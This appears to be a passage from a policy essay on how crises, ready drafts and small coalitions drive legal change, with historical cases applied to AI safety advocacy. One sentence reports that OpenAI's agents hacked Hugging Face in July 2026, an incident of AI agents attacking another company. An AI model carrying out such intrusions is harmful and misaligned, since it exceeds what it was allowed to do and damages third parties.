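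Gilens's data also show an advantage for those who oppose change. Policy changes with narrow majority support happened about 30% of the time, and changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only 43% of the time. Even strong support from both affluent Americans and interest groups raised the rate only to 56%. Where at least one interest group took a position, most groups opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%. Of the 185 policies on which rich and middle-income Americans disagreed, the side that wanted no change won 125.

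Veto points explain much of why organised minorities can prevail over majorities. Suppose a bill has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers and then past a governor, with an 80% chance at each of the five stages. If the stages are independent, its overall chance is 33%. Supporters who make one stage certain raise that to 41%, while opponents who cut one stage from 80% to 20% reduce it to 8%. Opponents can target the weakest stage, and they don't have to agree on an alternative, while supporters have to agree on a text.

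Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. As long as few binding rules for AI exist, this mostly helps developers, who can keep the status quo by blocking new bills. To preempt state laws, however, they need Congress to act. A small safety coalition should therefore find it easier to defend a state law against Congress than to get a federal one passed.

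## How crises turn waiting proposals into law

Opponents of a bill can usually win by delaying it. A crisis can take that option away for a few weeks, and proposals that have waited for years sometimes become law in that time. This happens in four steps. First, people suffer a harm or come close to one. Second, officials need a response they can announce soon. Third, someone they trust gives them an existing draft. Fourth, opponents lose the power to delay, because whoever holds up the response risks being blamed for the next disaster.

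The last step matters because the chances at each stage multiply. The five-stage bill described earlier had an 80% chance at each stage, and so a 33% chance of passing. If a crisis raises the chance at each stage to 95%, the bill's chance of passing rises to 77%, even though its supporters have gained no members or money.

### Where the theory comes from

The economist Milton Friedman described most of this process in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, reprinted in part in Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). He thought that governments hardly change except in a crisis, "actual or perceived", and that what they do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He concluded that people like him should keep alternatives to existing policy alive until officials need them. Friedman was an advocate describing his own job, and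 he doesn't test the claim in the passage. Critics such as the writer Naomi Klein see the same process as a way to impose policies that voters would refuse in calmer times.

The political scientist John Kingdon turned the idea into a theory in 1984. He divided policymaking into three streams: the problems that compete for officials' attention, the policies that specialists develop, and the politics of the moment, such as the public mood and who holds office. The streams are largely independent, so specialists may spend years on a solution that no official is looking for. Occasionally a policy window opens. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, "policy entrepreneurs", who put a lot of time and energy into a change, can then join the streams by showing that their solution fits the problem officials are worried about.

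Kingdon built the theory to explain how an issue gets onto the agenda, and researchers only later extended it to the decision itself. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates the two stages and counts a policy as adopted only when officials have chosen it over competing ideas and made it formal policy. A proposal can therefore get attention and still not be adopted. DeLeo and colleagues also report complaints that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean. If "policy window" just means the time when a law passed, no case could disprove the theory.

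Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the first step in *After Disaster*, which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. He found that they lead to different kinds of politics. The damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 was easy to see, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over spill cleanups. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had less tangible effects, and nuclear power was already a polarised issue. Birkland found that the accident had less effect on policy. An AI incident that consists of stolen passwords and server logs is probably closer to Three Mile Island.

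Organised groups also fight over what an event means. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that after a disaster some groups try to expand an issue while others try to contain it. Birkland's later *Lessons of Disaster* gives conditions for change that include media attention, salience for much of the public, groups that already campaign on the issue, and policy ideas that predate the event.

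In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the Substack writer gabsherm advises AI safety advocates to get to know legislative staff years before a crisis, because members of Congress listen to people close to them before they listen to outside experts. The writer also advises advocates to keep proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, and to circulate their account of the problem before companies or journalists supply a different one. In gabsherm's view, AI makes this more urgent because the danger may grow within years, so a coalition that loses once may not have time to regroup.

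This advice rests on the claim that earlier drafts, relationships and trust determine the content of crisis laws "almost entirely". The examples gabsherm gives are the PATRIOT Act, the 2008 bank rescue and the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. The 1962 drug amendments are an older and better documented case.

### Four American laws

Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226* records the 1962 House roll call, and the newspaper headline *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous* shows the result in the Senate.

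| Law | Event | Votes | Signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug Amendments | Thalidomide becomes front-page news, July 1962 | House 347–0; Senate unanimous | 10 October 1962 |
| PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | House 357–66; Senate 98–1 | 26 October 2001 |
| Bank rescue (Emergency Economic Stabilization Act) | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | House 205–228, then 263–171; Senate 74–25 | 3 October 2008 |
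| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | SolarWinds hack becomes public, December 2020 | Passed inside a spending bill; Senate 68–31 | 15 March 2022 |

#### The drug amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver began his hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. During them, a former company executive said that some medicines didn't work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961, but it made no progress. The historian John Swann says in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and members of Kefauver's own party opposed it. The White House didn't back it either.

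Meanwhile Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative on sale in more than 40 countries, because she found the evidence of its safety too weak. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. A cardiologist told Congress about the link the following spring, and a couple of American news reports appeared, but the story got little more attention. In July 1962 Kefauver's staff leaked the story to the Washington Post, which put Kelsey's refusal on its front page, and other news outlets then covered it.

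The birth defects did not draw American attention by themselves. They had been news in Germany for more than half a year before a sponsor who needed a scandal made them news in America. The United States narrowly avoided most of the harm, since by FDA figures the drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide and only about 17 there.

Time's *Medicine* (1962) credits the law to national shock over thalidomide, not to Kefauver's three years of hearings. Leaders in both chambers heard the public's anguish and feared it would turn to anger. The public evidently wanted protection from dangerous drugs, but that doesn't show how many people supported this bill, and much of the bill had little to do with thalidomide. Its most important new requirement was proof that a drug works. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative but wasn't safe, and the 1938 law, which Kelsey was applying, already required proof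 of safety.

The provisions listed by the Congressional Research Service differ in origin. The controls on experimental drugs closely fit the harm from thalidomide, because its American distributor had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors in the name of research. So does the end of automatic approval, which had let a drug go on sale if the FDA failed to act in time. The rules on effectiveness, advertising and generic names addressed complaints from Kefauver's hearings and from the FDA itself.

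Kefauver's inquiry had aimed to bring down prices, but his opponents defeated the provision meant to do so. Time expected the law to make little difference to leading companies. The effectiveness requirement has lasted for more than sixty years and is the reason companies run large randomised trials before they sell a drug.

#### The PATRIOT Act

Eight days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department had a draft of what became the PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's powers to tap phones, monitor internet use and demand records. The department could move that fast because many of the ideas were old. Congress had declined to grant some similar wiretap powers after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, so a crisis and a ready proposal had not been enough that time. The 2001 attacks killed far more people, and most people expected another attack.

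In a Pew survey that September, 55% of Americans thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, and 35% disagreed. The majority accepted the general idea, but few people could have named or weighed the powers in the act.

Sceptics in Congress obtained an expiry date of December 2005 for many of the surveillance powers. This mostly postponed the argument. Congress made most of those powers permanent in 2006, though two of the best-known lapsed in 2020. The speed also left little room for learning. Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* uses the act as its main example of a policy that changed abruptly after a disaster with hardly any effort to learn from it.

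#### The bank rescue

gabsherm writes that the terms of the 2008 rescue grew out of a three-page proposal which the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. This runs two documents together. In April 2008, a month after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, the Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote a memo of about ten pages called "Break the Glass". It set out a plan to buy up to $500 billion of mortgage assets from banks, along with some alternatives. The three-page text was a bill that the Treasury sent to Congress on 20 September, five days after Lehman Brothers failed, and it asked for $700 billion. The main idea was five months old, then, but the bill was new.

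Congress also rewrote the three-page proposal. The House voted the rescue bill down on 29 September, and the Dow Jones share index fell by 7% that day. The Senate then passed a version of more than 400 pages, which included limits on executive pay, an oversight panel, more insurance for bank deposits and a package of tax breaks. The House passed that version four days after its first vote, with 58 more representatives in favour. Within two weeks, the Treasury changed course and announced that it would buy shares in banks, one of the alternatives in the April memo. The draft had given officials a head start and a list of options, but it had not determined the outcome.

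Public support depended on how the question was worded, as two polls taken on the same days in September show. Pew told people that the government was potentially investing billions to keep financial institutions and markets secure, and 57% called it the right thing to do. The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg asked whether the government should rescue failing private firms with taxpayers' dollars, and 55% said that was not its responsibility. Support for the Treasury's plan was low. In a Gallup poll on 24 September, 22% wanted Congress to pass it, 56% wanted something different and 11% wanted no action. Of the four laws, this one comes closest to being a specific policy that lacked majority support.

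#### Cyber incident reporting

The 2022 law makes operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It is based on a proposal from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up and which included four members of Congress. In March 2020 the commission published more than 80 recommendations, including a national reporting law. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers working for Russia had entered government networks through software from the company SolarWinds.

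This crisis took a long time to produce a law. A fuel pipeline shut down after another attack in May 2021, but Congress still dropped the reporting rule from that year's defence bill. The rule passed fifteen months after news of the SolarWinds attack, in the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Companies had objected to an earlier Senate proposal with a 24-hour deadline. The law gave them three days to report and protection from lawsuits over what they report. Hardly any voters can have had a view on this. The law also took a long time to have an effect, because the cybersecurity agency missed its October 2025 deadline for writing the detailed rules.

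gabsherm notes that the government carried out roughly 80% of the commission's recommendations over five years. That record is impressive, but it counts against the crisis theory as much as for it. Congress had put about 25 of the recommendations into a defence bill that cleared the Senate on 11 December 2020, two days before the SolarWinds hack became public. A good draft with sponsors inside Congress went a long way without a disaster.

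One of these four drafts came from a senator and the FDA, and the others came from the Justice Department, the Treasury and a commission that included legislators. None came from an outside campaign group, as gabsherm concedes for the three later laws. An advocacy group that wants to follow these examples needs both a good draft and an official who thinks of it as their own.

### International crises

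No legislature can pass a world law on AI, so global rules require governments to agree. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a study for the British institute Chatham House, argues that they probably won't until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and most other countries worry more about getting access to AI than about setting rules for it. The study compares three crises to find out when governments do act.

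The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the case in which reform succeeded. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets and froze credit in all the large economies at about the same time. Governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board, made the G20 their main venue for economic coordination, and agreed new capital rules for banks, known as Basel III. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these reforms to four conditions: the crisis harmed all major powers alike, experts understood its cause, suitable institutions already existed, and a few of those institutions had the authority to act fast. The crisis also hit poorer countries, but they had little say in the new rules.

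WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked files in over a third of England's hospital trusts and cost the health service £92 million. Britain's recently created National Cyber Security Centre was able to coordinate the response because of its technical reputation, and the government centralised its handling of cyber crises afterwards. Very little changed internationally, because no institution had both the mandate and a plan. The study credits WannaCry with helping to clarify which cyberattacks states regard as unacceptable, but its notes trace the United Nations norms on the subject back to 2015, so at most the attack gave governments a reason to repeat what they had already agreed.

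COVID-19 failed to transform global health law, which suggests that a crisis's scale and urgency are not enough. Official data record more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million. Yet governments improvised their own responses, competed for vaccines and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had no means of enforcement. Even the Pandemic Agreement that WHO member states adopted in 2025 leaves important commitments, such as those on sharing vaccines fairly, vague or voluntary. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises are least productive when people dispute their origin, when experts have become a partisan issue, and when governments can blame someone in particular.

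Three cases are too few to establish four conditions, and they don't isolate the effect of each one. COVID-19 harmed all the major powers, and the WHO already existed, so two of the conditions were at least partly present in the case that failed. The pandemic response lacked agreement on the facts and an institution with power. Those seem to be the conditions to worry about for AI, since companies hold most of the information on how their models fail, and governments would have to trust it.

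In the study's best example of a treaty prepared in advance, the United States had a full draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons years before governments were politically aligned. Countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 without a disaster to prompt them. As with the Solarium recommendations, the draft saved time once governments were willing.

### Crises that change nothing, and laws that miss

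Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in each two-year term, so some earlier text exists on almost any subject, and nearly every famous law has a draft behind it. It is more useful to know how often a crisis with a draft ready leads to a law. Suppose that 90 crises had a draft waiting and 18 of them produced a law based on it. A historian who studied only those 18 laws would find a draft every time, even though only one in five crises with a draft led to a law. Nobody seems to have made this count for real crises, so the claim that drafts decide the outcome is plausible but rests on selected successes.

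Birkland describes disasters, including some aviation accidents, that investigators examined thoroughly but that led to no change because of cost, bureaucratic delay or political opposition. He contrasts them with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after which NASA followed the investigators' advice and inspected heat shields much more closely. In his account, that kind of learning is the exception. More often, officials act before they understand the event, or they publish "lessons" that match what someone already wanted. Vice President Dick Cheney and his allies, for instance, used 11 September to argue for invading Iraq, which had nothing to do with the attacks.

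The reorganization of American disaster agencies after the 2001 attacks is a good example of a remedy that addressed the wrong problem. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well, and that the failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new Department of Homeland Security, which President Bush had at first been reluctant to create. The FBI and the CIA, which had the best chance of preventing another attack, stayed outside the department, while FEMA lacked the political power to do the same.

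Birkland thinks the new emphasis on terrorism left the country less able to cope with natural disasters, as the response to Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005. He is careful about the size of the effect, since FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks and Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency. Congress could make a similar mistake after a large cyberattack by AI agents. It could easily spend billions on network defences and leave the training of new models alone, because security contractors have proposals too and theirs are less controversial.

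A law that poorly fits the crisis that prompted it can still be good for the public. The 1962 rule requiring evidence that drugs work had little to do with thalidomide, and many people would now call it the best part of the law. Whether such a law helps depends on the quality of the waiting proposal, which the crisis does not improve.

### Do safety advocates need a disaster?

Many people who worry about AI assume that governments won't act until an AI system causes serious damage. They call such an event a warning shot, and some hope for one. The historical cases give their assumption some support, since rules on drugs, oil spills and banks all followed visible harm after experts had warned for years without success.

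Other advocates reply that these are the wrong comparisons. A legislator in 1961 could wait for a drug disaster because it was unlikely to kill her. An AI disaster might kill everyone, including the people in power, and might come without a smaller one first. These advocates compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously very early, and think the main obstacle is that politicians haven't yet understood the danger. Officials who believed this would have a strong motive to act. But the nuclear precedent is an awkward one, because two cities had already been destroyed when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed giving up the weapons in 1946, and the talks still failed. The argument also depends on officials responding to a danger that, in the message trials described earlier, was the least effective at getting ordinary people to act.

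Another objection is that governments may waste a warning shot. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to produce rules whether or not governments have prepared, and warn that the rules will be bad if they haven't. They want AI safety institutes to have formal emergency powers, with triggers agreed in advance and democratic oversight. They also want technical means to shut a model down, and private channels between rival governments, like the Cold War hotlines.

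The United States has cut back its preparation in several respects. gabsherm points out that the federal government revoked its order on evaluating AI risks, narrowed the mission of its AI Safety Institute and dissolved a board that reviewed major cyberattacks while it was in the middle of an investigation. Industry has more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. If a crisis came soon, the companies that a new law is supposed to regulate might well be the best placed to give officials a draft of it.

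The kind of incident also matters. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another AI company, so most people could regard the attack as somebody else's problem. An attack that closed a hospital or an airport would be harder to ignore, which is why some campaigners advise publicising the incidents that best fit the remedy they want. Kefauver's staff did this. It works best when the incident illustrates the danger, because opponents will look for any mismatch between the two, and experts who exaggerate may not be listened to again.

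AI incidents are also likely to share the features that kept COVID-19 from leading to much policy change. Investigators may struggle to establish what a model did and why, experts disagree publicly about how dangerous the technology is, and there will usually be one company or country to blame. Other developers can then attribute the incident to a careless rival. Such an incident will lead to a general rule only if someone quickly shows that the same thing could have happened at other companies, which requires access to their systems before the crisis begins.

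Nobody knows which harm will come first, either. A bill about rogue agents would be of little use after a terrorist used a chatbot to make a pathogen. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting agreements in modules. The core obligations would be settled in advance, and officials would choose the parts on particular sectors and institutions once they know what has gone wrong.

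## Small coalitions that changed policy against public or official opinion

Small groups of outsiders have sometimes changed policy without a disaster as large as those that led to the crisis laws. In the four cases below, a few scientists, legislators or campaigners won decisions that most voters opposed, had no view on or had not asked for. Because all four campaigns succeeded and much of what we know about them comes from participants, it is easy to give the advocates too much credit.

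One way to measure a coalition's influence is to subtract the probability of the decision without its advocacy from the probability with it. If a government had a 60% chance of banning a weapon anyway, and campaigners raised that to 80%, they contributed 20 percentage points, even if they credit themselves with the whole ban. Charlie Harrison, who has studied protests against new technologies, at first subtracted the probability without protest from 100%. A reader objected that an event can happen without having been certain, and Harrison changed his definition. Nobody can observe either probability, so any figure is a judgement. The measure also leaves out advocates who only speed up a decision or change its terms.

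### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson had been arguing for this since 1963, when he took a summer job at the government's arms control agency. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls a tour of Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre. A colonel showed him a building for making anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought that was the best possible reason to stop, because the United States could afford a nuclear arsenal and most countries couldn't, so a strategic weapon that anyone could buy would work against it.

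This argument appealed to officials who cared only about American power, but for years it had no effect. The agency's director suggested that the White House look into the subject, and the White House replied that it was too busy.

Meselson gained better access when Nixon chose Henry Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, as his national security adviser. When the two men later ran into each other at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about Meselson's issue, and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger passed on to the president. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a privately circulated 13-page paper from September 1969 on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons.

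The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) gives prominence to the airport meeting and to a petition that Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign. But Nixon had other reasons to act. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Utah, near a site where the Army had been testing nerve gas. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon rather than a biological one, but critics attacked the two programmes together. Representative Richard McCarthy demanded to know the policy on both. CBW Events, a chronology of the subject, quotes a 1969 complaint that for five years nobody had been able to work out how much the government was spending on them. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the administration urgently wanted to answer growing criticism, which the Vietnam War had fuelled. That criticism is different from majority demand,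 as most Americans probably had no settled view. Nixon also didn't need a vote in Congress.

As Meselson remembers it, the armed forces also had little use for the weapons. Commanders couldn't plan an attack without knowing what dose would make people ill, and for most agents nobody knew. The Army had found the dose for tularemia, or rabbit fever, by infecting volunteers and then treating them, but as far as Meselson knows the Air Force still didn't want the weapon. But *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme had succeeded by 1969 after 25 years of work, and that the United States then spent three years destroying its stocks. So the weapons were more advanced than Meselson suggests, though they were still easier to give up because the country had nuclear weapons.

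The best evidence of Meselson's own influence is a smaller decision a few months later about toxins. Living things make these poisons, but chemists can make some of them too, so Nixon's announcement had left their status unclear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the right to all toxins, while the State Department wanted to give them all up. Kissinger proposed a compromise that would allow toxins made by chemists. On the night of the decision, at Nixon's Florida retreat, Kissinger telephoned a friend he shared with Meselson to find Meselson's paper on toxins. Nixon then chose the complete ban that Meselson favoured.

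Kissinger later told Meselson that the only section of the paper that had mattered to Nixon was the one on the president's authority and credibility. Its main point, taken from a newspaper editorial, was that Nixon would look foolish if he renounced nerve gas and accepted botulism. Kissinger also said that nobody cared about toxins anyway. A trusted outsider probably has the most influence in cases like this, where the president's advisers disagree and little is at stake.

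This story rests largely on Meselson's memory, since neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the 1969 decision in his memoirs. There is some written support, as Meselson says the copy he gave Kissinger has an assistant's notes on it. Without Meselson, Nixon would probably still have cut back the biological programme, given the criticism and the weapons' limited use, but he might well have kept some toxins.

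The defence establishment kept its research on protection against biological attack, and Nixon gave up only the first use of chemical weapons. The decision has lasted in the United States, and it helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Britain had already drafted. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The treaty does not provide for inspections, and later talks to add them failed. Meselson partly blames the American drug industry's trade association, which assumed that inspections would hurt its members. When he asked the head of the drug company Merck about inspections, he was told that Merck's head would welcome them and that the association had never contacted him.

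Meselson's advice to advocates is to "go to the top". He admits that he might not have managed it without knowing Kissinger.

### The Nunn-Lugar programme

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but it raised the possibility that a disintegrating country would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, visited Gorbachev soon afterwards and came home convinced that the United States had to help. Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, wanted to send $1 billion in humanitarian aid. Their joint amendment to the defence bill would have paid for aid, dismantling weapons and even housing retired Soviet missile officers.

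The amendment failed. The historian Benjamin Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, attributes this mainly to a lack of White House support and the impression that the money was charity for the Soviet Union. The country was coming out of a recession, with an election a year away, and few members of Congress wanted to explain to voters why the government should pay for an old enemy's housing.

Yet within weeks the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a version focused on the weapons, according to the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, a critical account. The act let the Defense Department transfer up to $400 million to this work, according to *The Nunn-Lugar program*.

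Between the two attempts, Nunn found a Republican partner, Senator Richard Lugar, and both met Ashton Carter of Harvard, the main author of a report on what would happen to the Soviet arsenal if the country broke up. David Hamburg arranged the meeting. He ran the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation that had helped pay for the report. Carter briefed the two senators in Lugar's office and a larger group a few days later, then helped their staff write the bill. Soskis reports that several senators who had opposed the first version supported the second.

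Comparing the bill with the failed amendment can't isolate the effect of Carter's briefing, because too much else changed in the few weeks between them. Some accounts credit the experts with the different outcome because Congress and the problem were the same. But the bill also gained a Republican sponsor and a narrower purpose, and the Soviet Union came closer to collapse. Soviet analysts had also visited Washington to ask for help. A dissertation by Sara Kutchesfahani, which Soskis cites, gives these analysts more credit than anyone else for convincing the senators that this was an emergency.

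The senators also needed less persuading than the story implies. Nunn was worried about the weapons before he saw the report. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ask an Expert* (2016), Lugar traced his interest to arms talks in Geneva in 1986. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed something similar without the report, but almost certainly not as fast. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, so a delay of even a few months might have mattered. Soskis could not establish how much of the bill's content came from the experts.

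Unlike Meselson, the experts also had to persuade legislators, but they never had to persuade the public. The parts of the bill that voters might have disliked were easy to change. The programme was funded from the defence budget and paid American contractors for much of the work, which made it look less like foreign aid. The White House had done little to help, but Nunn and Lugar briefed President George H. W. Bush, according to the Department of War's *Carter*, and he signed the act.

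Soskis reports that the programme had eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 long-range missiles by 2009. It probably helped that its advocates went on to run it. Carter oversaw it at the Pentagon under President Clinton, and William Perry, another of the experts, became defence secretary. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, but according to *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, the programme still works with other countries and now also covers biological risks.

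### The end of hanging in Britain

Few voters followed the subjects Meselson and Carter dealt with, but almost everyone in Britain had an opinion on hanging. Polls in the 1960s regularly found large majorities in favour of keeping it. Parliament still suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965 and made the change permanent in 1969.

The sponsor was Sydney Silverman, a Labour member of Parliament (MP) who had been trying for decades to abolish the death penalty. The House of Commons had voted to suspend hanging in 1948 and again in 1956, but the unelected House of Lords blocked it both times. In 1957 a Conservative government compromised by keeping the death penalty only for certain kinds of murder, such as shootings and killings during a theft. This made the law harder to defend, because someone who shot a man in a panic could hang while a poisoner who had planned for months could not.

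Several executions, rather than a single focusing event, had troubled people who otherwise supported the death penalty. In 1950 Britain hanged Timothy Evans for the murder of his baby daughter. Three years later the police discovered that John Christie, a neighbour who had testified against him, was a serial killer.

Labour won the election of October 1964, and the new government gave Silverman's bill parliamentary time and a free vote, in which the parties didn't tell their MPs how to vote. The Commons backed the bill by 355 to 170, and this time the Lords agreed. Opponents got a five-year limit, after which hanging would return unless both chambers voted to make abolition permanent. The Commons did so by 343 to 185 in December 1969, with an election approaching.

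The free vote helps explain how so many MPs could defy their voters. If neither party campaigns on an issue, a voter who cares about it has to judge individual candidates, and most people vote for a party. In the 1966 election, for example, Patrick Downey, whose young niece was killed in the Moors murders, stood against Silverman and called for the return of hanging. He won about 5,000 votes, a strong result for an independent, but Silverman kept his seat.

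The National Campaign for the Abolition of Capital Punishment, which the publisher Victor Gollancz and the writer Arthur Koestler helped to found in 1955, gave the cause prominence and intellectual support. But the Commons had already voted for suspension by then, and Labour's victory brought in more MPs who already agreed. Abolition would probably have come eventually without the campaigners, but it might have taken much longer. France kept the guillotine until 1981, and also gave it up against majority opinion. Silverman's main contribution was probably to have a bill and enough supporters ready each time the political situation improved.

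Parliament has repeatedly refused to bring back hanging. In 1983, just after a Conservative landslide, MPs rejected it by 368 votes to 223. Support for the death penalty in the British Social Attitudes survey did not fall below half until 2014, almost fifty years after Silverman's act.

### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

A powerful industry backed genetically modified (GM) crops. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and in 1998 the seed company Monsanto spent $5 million on one advertising campaign in Europe. Activists had been questioning the technology since the 1980s, when most Europeans had never heard of it and most politicians didn't care.

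Between 1996 and 1999, the share of people opposed to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. By the time governments acted, campaigners often had majority support, which they had helped to create. They did this without large crowds. Harrison found no protest from the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people, but a few activists dressed as superheroes could get into the newspapers by occupying a Monsanto office.

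They also benefited from unrelated events. In 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, which destroyed much of the public's trust in official assurances about food. The following year scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. GM crops had harmed no one, and Harrison accepts that the scientific consensus considers GM food safe and that Europe over-regulated it. The campaign may therefore have produced a bad policy, even if its tactics are worth studying.

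Friends of the Earth and other groups also pressed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and other large European chains followed within about a year. The change cost the chains little, because GM food was hardly cheaper and had no other benefit for shoppers. It also showed politicians that a ban wouldn't upset consumers.

By June 1999, several countries had banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. That month, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until stricter rules were in place. The five governments had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where national governments vote, and 26 were then enough to prevent an approval there. The European Commission could legally have approved crops over their objections, as it had done with a type of maize in 1997, but this time it chose not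 to, and approvals stopped for several years.

Campaigners had allies inside some of these governments, including Green ministers in France. Their proposal was simple, since officials only had to refuse to sign approvals. Industry eventually got approvals restarted, under strict rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina also won a trade case against the moratorium in 2006. Neither change led to much GM farming in Europe, which by 2018 grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

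Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. He made similar estimates for other cases.

| Decision | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Stronger British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
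| President Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment on reflecting sunlight | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

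The GM estimate is the best supported, because Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on that history and surveyed six expert historians. Most of the other estimates rest on a few hours' reading each, and he says he isn't certain of his interpretation of those cases. He also says he has taken part in AI protests. He looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, so the table can't show how often protest works.

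The order of the estimates suggests that protest had the most effect where a single government or university could reverse its own decision, and less where nuclear weapons or an international treaty were involved. The SCoPEx team postponed its test flight about a month after an open letter from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, but few companies with billions invested would give way to such a letter.

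### What is different about AI

The first difference is AI's commercial value. No company depended on anthrax or hanging for revenue, and supermarkets could drop GM ingredients without losing customers. Many people use AI every day and would notice if it got worse. A ban on training larger models would let them keep current products, but investors are funding the next ones. Harrison doubts that boycotts would stop AI development, partly because developers were losing money on their models anyway and gave many of them away. He is more hopeful about changing particular company policies. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. AI companies depend on a small number of researchers, so pressure from employees could matter more than pressure from customers.

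In 2023 Harrison thought that AI companies probably lobbied less than the biotechnology industry had in the 1990s, but warned that this could change quickly. Given the size of the AI lobby today, his comparison is no longer very reassuring. He also thought that the biggest obstacle to a pause was that no politician supported one. The bill from Sanders and Casar has since given a pause sponsors in Congress, though far fewer than a majority.

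Rivalry between states is probably the harder problem. Nixon could give up biological weapons unilaterally because he kept his nuclear ones, and in 1991 the Soviet Union was asking for help. An American president who restricted frontier AI would give up something he believes China wants, with no equivalent in reserve. Meselson's argument applies to part of the problem. The United States has no interest in AI that lets any small group design a pathogen cheaply, so it has a selfish reason to restrict that capability even if its rivals don't restrict it. The argument is weaker for the most capable models, which are so expensive that the leading countries can hope to keep them to themselves.

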